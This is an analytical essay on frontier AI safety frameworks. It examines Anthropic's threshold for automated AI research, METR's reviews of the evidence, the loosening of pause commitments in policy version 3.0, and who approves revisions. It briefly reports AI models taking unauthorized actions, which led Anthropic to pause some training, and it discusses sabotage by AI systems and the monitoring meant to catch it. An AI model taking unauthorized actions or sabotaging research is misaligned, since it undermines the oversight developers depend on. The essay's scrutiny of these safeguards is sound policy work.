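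An AI company that tests repeatedly can make two opposite errors. If it checks for danger every month, it will get some false alarms, and each will lead to an unnecessary safeguard for a while. If it adjusts a test and reruns it until the model passes, it may get false reassurance, which could do far more harm. By the argument above, the company should correct strictly for false reassurance and can be relaxed about false alarms. At a minimum, it should report how many times it ran a test before the model passed.

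Sequential methods don't transfer perfectly to AI, because they assume that the quantity being measured stays the same, while the abilities of a company's models keep growing. An early alarm that would probably be a fluke in a drug trial may, in AI, be the first sign of a real trend.

### Anthropic's February 2026 risk report

The most closely documented dispute over evidence so far arose from Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which roughly requires progress to run at twice its old pace with AI plausibly responsible. The dispute began with the company's February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research in any field. The argument relied partly on a survey in which staff described how they used the model.

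METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought Anthropic's survey revealed little about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

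METR also objected that the report overlooked an important possibility, that AI might greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it, and that this could contribute to the same danger. METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, along with other evidence that would show changes sooner.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but more evidence had emerged since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. Anthropic's evidence was therefore inadequate when the company published it, even though METR accepted the conclusion. This matters for revisions because a company that accepts weak evidence for a correct conclusion will probably also accept it for a wrong one. METR also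 wrote an updated review because it expected Anthropic to change the public report in response.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

More evidence appeared over the next few months, but it was not much easier to interpret. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported an eightfold rise in code output. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, but METR argued in a note that the productivity of Anthropic's researchers had plausibly more than doubled.

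Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) noted that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code for the company's products and internal systems. Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It still rated the risk from automated research as low. According to ai.rud.is, it was less confident in that rating than before, partly because its models were scoring near the maximum on its best task-based tests.

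Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, described a less confident private version that Anthropic had shown to METR. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators, signs that appear before better models do, implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

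METR has the better argument on the wording. Both phrases are accurate, but "less than a factor of 2" would be just as accurate if the estimate were 1.2, and readers would take it to mean that the company was comfortably below its threshold. The uncertainty is large enough that 1.97 is practically the same as 2.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by then. Both can be true because the threshold is an early warning, which a company can cross before the risk becomes high. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, added that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward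 thinking the company had not yet crossed it.

Much therefore depends on the standard of proof. To cross its threshold, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling, which it seems to have read as requiring a best estimate of at least 2. Under the standard OpenAI applied to Astra, Anthropic would have had to act no later than August, since it had privately written that a factor above 2 was plausible. The formula leads to the same conclusion, because even a 30% chance that Anthropic had crossed the threshold would be well above almost any reasonable cutoff for adding safeguards.

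### METR's own measurement

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that, where tasks are well specified, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at about double their pace between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data from August 12 to October 29 and held around fifteen interviews.

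The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the test questions were, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa noted that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

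Updating an estimate repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm. If the true pace were 1.8 times the old one and the estimates were as uncertain as METR's interval suggests, each estimate would have roughly a one-in-four chance of coming out above 2. A company that updated its estimate with every new model would sooner or later get a figure above its threshold by chance. That risk is acceptable for an early warning. Waiting for an estimate clearly above 2 would also be a mistake, because it could take several more models.

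The result also depends on which models are included. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from Anthropic's released models alone could also reflect a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. The unreleased models made that explanation much less likely, but outsiders could not have known this from the public record. In its published assessments of individual models that autumn, Anthropic had given estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7.

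METR then had to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%. It called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra compared the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. But the threshold also requires the pace to be at least double what Anthropic would expect without AI's help, which can change whether Anthropic has crossed it.

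If the old pace was 1, the pace is now 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then progress without AI would run at 1.2. Anthropic would need twice that, a pace of 2.4, to meet the threshold, so it would fall short on METR's central figures. If AI's share stayed at 80%, Anthropic would meet the threshold at a pace of about 2.7, which is within METR's range. The figures are too rough to settle the matter, and more precise measurements wouldn't fully resolve the dispute because it is partly about which comparison to make.

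### Rating this evidence with GRADE

GRADE offers a way to examine what is wrong with evidence like this. Each of its five reasons for lowering a rating applies.

| GRADE's reason | How it arises with AI | Example from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that could bias results | Weak elicitation, or developers testing their own models | Staff estimating their own speed-up |
| Disagreement | Results that depend on which models one includes | 1.9 for Anthropic alone, 1.4 for all developers |
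| Indirectness | Benchmarks or code output instead of research progress | An eightfold rise in code output |
| Imprecision | Few models or few people | An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Unpublished results | Companies choosing what outsiders may see | Redaction of most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The rating would depend partly on who rated the evidence. METR saw the redacted evidence, so it would not need to mark it down for being unpublished, but everyone else would. Even METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Since observational evidence like this starts at low certainty, any of these problems could lower it to very low.

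Indirect evidence is a particular problem here. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra thought this fit METR's finding well. If training runs grow only at their old rate, better methods have to arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Testing a new method takes computing power as well as labor, so labor has to speed up by roughly the square of that figure. Cotra widened the range to 4 to 9 times to allow for uncertainty, then raised the estimate to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find.

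The calculation gives little independent support for the doubling, though. If we work backward from 12 and assume that training runs and better methods previously contributed equally, the overall pace would be about 2.2 times the old one if labor and computing power matter equally for finding better methods, but about 1.6 times if labor has a weight of only 0.3. The same poll result can therefore imply that Anthropic's pace has more than doubled or less than doubled, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

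GRADE lowers the rating for biased evidence, but in AI the direction of the bias also matters. Testers who barely try are likely to miss dangerous abilities, so their finding one is more convincing, while their finding none is only weak evidence that the ability is absent. GRADE's rule on biases that hide an effect could cover this.

The same reasoning works less well for tests that developers run themselves. A company may benefit from reporting that its own model is dangerous, because the report also suggests that its technology is powerful. That makes the report less believable than one that clearly goes against the company's interests.

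None of GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating fits saturated tests well. When a model scores near the maximum, the test can no longer measure how much more the model can do. The company loses its best evidence of safety, which was a low score suggesting that the model was far from the threshold, even though a high score doesn't prove that the model has crossed it. This tends to happen when models are close to the threshold and the company most needs the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that even public models' research abilities were getting harder to measure. To cover such cases, GRADE would need a sixth reason, which is that the test could not have detected the difference in question.

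A very low rating would mean that nobody should be confident about the pace in either direction. Nobody could then confidently say that the pace was below the threshold, so the rating would not be a reason for Anthropic to wait.

### The November determination

Anthropic announced its decision in documents for its planned stock market listing. In its first filing, on October 26, the company warned investors that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said it had determined that it met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

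| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since July 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Jul 15 | Date of the models that METR's review considers | 0 |
| Aug 14 | Anthropic publishes "less than a factor of 2" | 30 |
| Oct 29 | METR finishes its work at Anthropic | 106 |
| Nov 2 | Anthropic says it may imminently meet the threshold | 110 |
| Nov 5 | METR publishes its review and its own estimate | 113 |
| Nov 10 | Anthropic says it has met the threshold | 118 |

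At twice the old pace, progress that used to take nearly eight months would fit into those 118 days. The faster trend began around October 2025, more than a year before the determination. METR published a week after finishing its work, and most of the time had passed before it could publish anything, so the review caused little of the delay.

An acceleration also takes time to show up in benchmarks. Researchers must first work faster, then train a better model and test it, and it takes several such models to establish a trend. Zinner argued that this delay makes it important that the threshold allows a determination based on expectations. If Anthropic had to wait for benchmarks to confirm a doubling, it would already have done the accelerated research by the time the rules for it applied.

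But outsiders can't check expectations. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing. The filing also didn't identify the future models or give the amount or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expected from them. A day earlier, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (a report on the model's abilities and risks), Anthropic had said that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading, but together they make it hard to tell what changed between August and November. New data, a higher forecast, METR's review or a lower standard of proof could each explain the decision.

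Motive is hard to judge here because a company selling shares has a legal reason to disclose risks early and a commercial reason to show that its products are improving quickly. It also has strong reasons not to slow down. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had committed to buy $895.4 billion of computing power. But on September 12, while METR was still at work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down, as Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. He therefore seems to have been worried about the pace of progress two months before the company formally declared that it had met its threshold.

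Declaring the threshold met adds precautions, so weak evidence was enough to justify it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. On that view, uncertainty about the size of the speedup was a reason to declare the threshold met in August. Reversing that decision would require much stronger evidence, such as several generations of models with progress back near its old pace, and forecasts that outsiders could examine.

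It is less clear how much protection the determination adds. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to watch for security threats and concerning behavior by staff and AI systems. It also plans to test systematically whether its models pursue the goals it intends. In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Meeting the threshold can also make an external review compulsory. But if Anthropic met the threshold because of what it expects of future models, it could argue that no existing model has crossed it and that the review is not yet required.

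## How commitments are softened or withdrawn

In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, withdrawing its promise to stop work if its safeguards weren't ready. The promise was therefore no longer in force when Anthropic declared that November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Companies have also loosened their frameworks in smaller ways, by changing a deadline, a definition or an exception. But version 3.0 is probably the most important case so far, and Anthropic explained its reasons at length.

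### The old promise and its exceptions

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures would "keep risks below acceptable levels". If a model was about to reach a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would have to wait.

The promise always had an exception, which GovAI found in a footnote. Anthropic widened it in 2024 and turned the whole arrangement around in 2026:

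| Version | Normal rule | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | Pause if safeguards are not ready | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–2025) | The same | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (2026) | No general duty to pause | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals are careful |

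In 2024, Anthropic widened the exception, which had covered something close to a war, to cover ordinary competition. It said that if it used the wider exception, it would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. But in the changelog for version 2.0, Anthropic wrote that it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and it left the wider exception out of its list of the most notable changes. The 2024 change fits the definition of quiet weakening better than the 2026 rewrite, which Anthropic announced and explained.

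### What Anthropic promises now

In version 3.0 of its safety framework, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own, and kept that wording in version 3.4.

| Threshold in version 3.0 | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
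|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as the current ones | A strong argument that access to the model, or theft of its weights, won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Extend those safeguards to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against states |
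| Sabotage by AI systems | Report on abilities, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that AI systems won't carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research | Security projects, records of critical development work, alignment tests and externally reviewed risk reports | A strong argument that covers states, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals |

The two columns are similar in the first row, where Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. They differ much more in the last row, where the company's plan lists activities but the recommendation describes a result. Anthropic could complete every activity and still be unable to show that its model is safe.

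Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals on which it grades itself. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic says it will try not to make them less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. It similarly promised that if it describes a safeguard in a risk report, it will either keep to that description or report the change, and it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly raise the risk. These rules against backsliding are mild, but the old policy's main promise had nothing like them. However, GovAI noted that it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to follow its own plan.

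### The clauses on competitors

Three commitments in Version 3.0 depend on what rivals do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

- If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
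- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections and delay until it does.
- If there is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it. It won't necessarily delay.

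None of these clauses requires a developer to delay when the race is close and at least one rival is careless, which is when a developer would find it hardest to delay voluntarily.

Both duties to delay also require good evidence about other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the duties apply. If it can't find out how a rival protects its models, it has no duty to wait. Under the old policy, uncertainty about rivals favored pausing, because Anthropic needed a reason to use the exception. GovAI describes this as a change of baseline, from strong safeguards that Anthropic could relax to weaker ones that it may strengthen. The change also means that Anthropic needs strong evidence to add a protection, when weak evidence should be enough.

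### Karnofsky's defense

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it since February 2025. He argued that the old policy required things Anthropic couldn't do in time. It implied that the company would have to protect its models' weights from state-backed thieves once the models reached certain capability levels, which its leaders thought could well happen within two years. He saw no way to do that without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down enough to have a similar effect.

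To show the scale of the problem, Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND called its highest security level, SL5, "currently not possible". But the standard that Anthropic changed from a promise to an industry recommendation was roughly SL4, one level lower. RAND's judgment therefore supports the claim that Anthropic would eventually have faced an impossible requirement, but it is weaker evidence that the next requirement was impossible.

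Karnofsky also thought the old promise distorted Anthropic's risk assessments. If finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force a pause, everyone involved had a reason to find that it hadn't. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure. Later events partly support his view. In August 2026, with the promise gone, Anthropic still described its speedup in more reassuring terms in public than in private, so the promise can't have been the only source of reluctance. But in November it declared the threshold met on the basis of models it didn't yet have, which would have been much harder if the declaration had meant stopping work.

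Karnofsky's third argument concerned the long period in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but can't show that it is high either. Anthropic strengthened its biological safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after supporting a large laboratory trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expected a company that paused at that stage to look alarmist and convince nobody, and its rivals to treat the pause as an opportunity.

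This seems right about biology, where trials take months and newer models are available by the time the trials finish. It fits cybersecurity less well. OpenAI was at first unable to rule out Critical ability in Astra, then confirmed it in less than four weeks, because testers can check directly whether a model breaks into a system.

Karnofsky preferred to change the policy early because dropping a promise at the last moment would teach other companies that they can drop such promises once they become inconvenient. In version 3.0, Anthropic gave up the promise before it had to, acknowledging that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". Acting early was more honest than waiting, but it also meant that Anthropic never had to name a rival that was crossing a threshold without safeguards, or explain why it would follow.

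### Whether an unconditional promise became conditional

Critics objected that Anthropic had turned an unconditional promise into a conditional one. Some reported that employees had repeatedly told them the policy was binding, and argued that people had made career decisions on that basis. They said that if the promise had depended on what rivals did, Anthropic could have written that plainly. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, and that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically.

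The texts don't fully support either side. In 2023 the promise was close to unconditional, since almost nothing would have counted as an extreme emergency. By late 2024 it plainly depended on what rivals did. The critics' description therefore fits version 2.0 better than version 3.0. Karnofsky's statement that Anthropic had always reserved the right to give up key commitments if others didn't share them is accurate for the later versions but overstated for the first. Even in 2025, Anthropic stated the promise without conditions at the top of the document and put the exception in a footnote. GovAI faulted the company for not correcting the impression this gave.

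Critics also questioned the argument that careful companies must keep up so that careless ones don't set the pace. They pointed out that a company that keeps up with a careless rival by cutting the same corners has become careless too. Anthropic partly answers this objection by promising to maintain its existing safeguards whatever others do, but that promise doesn't cover safeguards it hasn't built yet.

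GovAI's researchers viewed the rewrite rather negatively at first but became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures. They preferred the third option, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

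Anthropic could also have kept pausing as the default and made the exception harder to use, for example by requiring itself to publish its evidence about the rival first. This would not have solved the problem of distorted assessments that Karnofsky raised, but Anthropic would still have had to justify continuing. GovAI thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its roadmap goals. It also worried that other companies would copy the looser commitments but not the risk reports.

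### Smaller changes

Most loosening happens on a smaller scale. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. In the next version of its policy, it doubled the interval to six months. Anthropic argued that this would lead to better tests, which may be true, but missing a deadline by three days only shows a need for a short grace period. Anthropic still had to run a full assessment whenever effective compute grew fourfold, which limited the effect of the longer interval.

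In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. It said that thresholds don't always fit into levels, and promised instead to reconsider the full list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The old rule set a deadline for finishing the tests, while the new one requires only a review. The deadline matters because a company can build a model before finishing the rules for it. OpenAI was still working out its rules for Critical models when it already had one, Astra.

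Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, excluded more insiders from the security standard. Only eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Previously, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. One of its reasons for the wider exclusion was that the main danger from automated research was sabotage by AI systems inside the company, not theft.

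Karnofsky later wrote that people at Anthropic had disagreed about whether the standard covered technical staff with authorized access to the weights, and that protecting against them would have been unrealistic in the time available. The changelog lists a different reason for the change, and these issues may not have caused it. But anyone trying to judge an edit made eight days before a launch would have wanted to know about the disagreement and the time constraint.

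OpenAI added its clause about rivals in April 2025. If another company releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had warned that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether others adopted similar protections. By the spring of 2025, the three oldest frameworks all depended in some way on what competitors did.

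OpenAI's conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 exception, and they keep the strong safeguards as the default. They still have two weaknesses. Staying more protective than a rival means little if the rival has almost no protection. Each company can also truthfully say that its own contribution to the risk is small, even when the contributions add up to a meaningful increase. If five companies loosened their safeguards and each added 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, the total would rise by about one percentage point.

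### The commitment problem

A promise to pause is useful mainly when a company would rather continue. If the company can rewrite the promise at that moment, outsiders have little reason to rely on it. But a fixed promise may turn out to be wrong, and keeping it could waste effort or even do harm.

A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Let r be the probability that the promise is right when it finally binds, B the benefit of keeping it if it is right, and W the harm of keeping it if it is wrong. A fixed promise is then worth

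rB − (1 − r)W

Now suppose the company can revise the promise. It drops a right promise with probability x and a wrong one with probability y. Being able to revise is better than being bound if

x/y < (1 − r)W / (rB)

So what counts is how much more often the company drops bad promises than good ones. If keeping a right promise does twice as much good as keeping a wrong one does harm, and the company always drops wrong promises, the limits are as follows:

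| Chance that the promise is right | Revision is better if the company drops right promises less than |
|---|---|
| 20% | Always better |
| 50% | 50% of the time |
| 70% | 21% of the time |
| 90% | 6% of the time |

Part of the dispute over version 3.0 is about the first column. Karnofsky thought a promise to pause unilaterally would probably be wrong when it took effect. If so, the freedom to revise it does little harm. People who thought the promise was probably right should accept that freedom only if they trust the company to keep good promises under pressure.

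Karnofsky wanted it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but not hard to change every policy for any reason. In the model, this means lowering x without lowering y. Delays and extra paperwork don't achieve that if they make all changes equally difficult, because they leave the ratio of x to y unchanged, so a better rule would have to distinguish good reasons from bad ones.

The model omits the effect a promise can have before it forces a company to do anything. Karnofsky credited the old policy with pushing Anthropic to build much better defenses against jailbreaks than it otherwise would have. He thought most of that pressure came from having a public goal that the leadership supported, and little from the threat of having to stop. If so, the roadmap could preserve much of the effect, but a company that often lowered its goals would gradually lose it.

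### A rule against backsliding

US water law has a rule that sorts reasons in this way. Under the Clean Water Act, factories and sewage plants need permits that limit what they discharge, and each permit lasts at most five years. In 1987 Congress added a section, 402(o), which generally forbids regulators to make certain limits looser when they renew or change a permit. It allows exceptions only on listed grounds. The main ones can be compared with changes to safety frameworks:

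| Ground for a looser limit | Comparable case in AI | Would it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| The plant has changed substantially | A company withdraws a model from public use and wants to drop its public filters | Probably |
| New information would have justified a looser limit originally | Anthropic decides that early signs of self-replication don't require stronger safeguards | Only with evidence, and Anthropic mainly reported a change of view |
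| The original permit contained a technical mistake | Anthropic concludes that its old policy was badly designed | Arguably |
| Events beyond the holder's control, with no reasonable remedy | Rivals race ahead without safeguards | Not in February 2026, since this had not yet happened |
| The holder installed and properly ran the required equipment but still fell short | Anthropic misses its evaluation deadline by three days | Only for the three days |

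In the last case, the Act lets the new limit reflect what the plant actually achieved. Under the same rule, the interval for Anthropic's evaluations would have been three months and three days.

Even when one of these grounds applies, the Act doesn't allow the new limit to be looser than the national standards in force or to lead to a violation of the standards for the river or lake. Safety frameworks have no common minimum like this, although Anthropic has set its own by promising to maintain its existing safeguards.

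Some of the Act's details would transfer badly to AI. Under the Act, a new test method doesn't count as new information, presumably because a plant's pollution doesn't become less harmful when someone measures it differently. But a better AI test is often the best reason to change a threshold. A company could be allowed to justify a change with a better test if it published the results of both the old and the new one. Loosening is also usually easy to see in a limit set in milligrams per liter, and much harder to see in a threshold written in words.

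Version 3.0 would probably have had to rely on the ground of mistake, since Karnofsky described the rewrite as mainly about fixing design flaws. That ground is the easiest to abuse because a company can call almost any inconvenient promise a mistake. Under the Clean Water Act, the regulator decides whether there was a mistake, whereas a company with a safety framework decides this for itself.

### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

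Anthropic then paused, although it had not promised to. On November 30, its chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which described several delays at the company. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable".

News coverage tended to conflate Anthropic's separate measures. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) both reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for blocking misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved monitoring. Separately, it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of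 training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted the passage on this delay. Amodei wrote that it would run from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that no incident had caused it.

Amodei presented these steps as voluntary, which fits the policy. Anthropic's February clause about having a clear lead would hardly have applied, since he described the leading US companies as rarely more than a few months apart.

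The pause counts against a simple version of the critics' fear, that Anthropic would never stop once it had dropped the promise. Karnofsky predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this one. Anthropic's delay doesn't contradict him, because the policy didn't require it. OpenAI's slowdown in August is harder to reconcile with his prediction, since OpenAI was at least partly applying a written rule. But both lasted weeks, and the pauses Karnofsky considered unrealistic might have lasted years.

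A promise would still have helped. Without one, if Anthropic had released its new models on schedule, outsiders could not have pointed to a broken commitment and might never have learned that the classifiers fell short. Anthropic also left itself to judge when the delay should end. Amodei said it could continue if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had been somewhat more specific after its models took unauthorized actions in the summer. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job.

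Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up with the November delay. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. Another thought Anthropic would not risk faking such a public announcement, because an employee would probably expose it. Investors weren't alarmed. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. This weakens the argument that a company can't afford to be careful alone, at least for a short delay with a likely end date. Investors might have reacted very differently to an open-ended delay.

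### Thresholds shared by several companies

Much of the case for version 3.0 depends on rivals continuing development while Anthropic waits. That argument would be much weaker if all the leading companies had to stop at the same threshold.

At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. The commitment made no exception for companies with careless rivals, so Anthropic's later refusal to commit unless its rivals do is hard to reconcile with that promise. But each company sets its own thresholds under the Seoul commitments, so it can also change them.

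More recent proposals would take some of that choice away. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic suggests that third parties should decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. Until governments set up such a process, auditors or standards bodies could fill this role by agreement with the companies. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Johnson reported that Amodei had raised two ways of slowing development: limiting the computing power used for AI research, or blocking the training and release of new models until the matching safeguards exist. Amodei preferred the second because it rewards companies for building safer technology. A federal center could decide when a pause was warranted.

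A shared threshold requires a shared definition, which doesn't exist yet. If AI progress ran at three times its old pace, it might meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research, but it would not meet OpenAI's lagging indicator, which requires five times the 2024 pace.

The companies would also need a way to start together. If every company adopted Anthropic's clause about careful competitors, under which it must be careful if all the others are, they could all still be careless without breaking a promise, because each would be waiting for the rest. An outside body that announced when the threshold had been met, and checked who complied, would remove the need to wait. Without such a body, an agreement among competitors to hold back their products might also raise antitrust problems.

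Shared thresholds would be harder to weaken quietly, but also harder to correct, because a company would need its rivals' consent to change one. The difficulty of correcting them is less of a problem if the shared threshold is only a minimum, like the national standards for water, and each company can still set a stricter one.

How long a shared pause could last depends on who takes part. Amodei estimated that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By that estimate, US companies could delay longer together than any of them could alone, but they would lose their lead if they paused for more than a year without China's agreement.

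## Who approves a revision

Each company currently approves changes to its own framework. The procedures differ mainly in who has to agree and whether those people gain when the company moves faster. If several companies shared a threshold, they would need an outside body to approve changes to it.

### Anthropic

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's website summaries of versions 3.0 to 3.3 list no change to this procedure.

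Under version 2.2, the Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets unclear passages and approves training and release decisions. Combining these jobs makes some sense, since the person who applies a rule is likely to notice first when it stops working. But it also lets that person reinterpret a rule without the board approval that an amendment requires. Anthropic could have settled the two meanings of "double" this way, but it chose to amend the policy.

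Anthropic employees can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. In March 2026, the company published updated rules that added reporting channels and a way to ask informally about possible violations. These rules are less useful to an employee who thinks an amendment is a mistake, because once the board approves a looser rule, the conduct it newly allows is no longer a breach that employees can report.

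The Trust is the most independent body in this process. Its members hold no equity in Anthropic and are independent of its management and investors (Anthropic, 2026). They serve one-year terms and elect their successors. But *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the founders helped choose the first trustees. In the same article, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law called selecting five people for such consequential decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

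Version 3.2 gave the Trust a stronger role in risk reports. The Trust can request external reviews and approve the reviewers Anthropic selects, and it now gets regular briefings from the company. These powers help it learn about risks, but they don't let it block an amendment. The board must consult the Trust about a change but can approve it over the Trust's objection. The Trust could respond by replacing directors, since it appoints and can remove four of the seven. That would be a drastic response to a disagreement over a threshold, and the new text might take effect before the new directors arrived.

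Whether the Trust's appointees could stop a bad amendment depends partly on the vote count. If the board decides by simple majority and has no vacancies, the three other directors need one of the Trust's four appointees to vote with them to pass an amendment. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that one of the Trust's seats was vacant in October 2026 and that the chief executive breaks ties. The three other directors could then have passed an amendment against the votes of all three Trust appointees. There is no sign that this happened, and the Trust can fill the seat itself.

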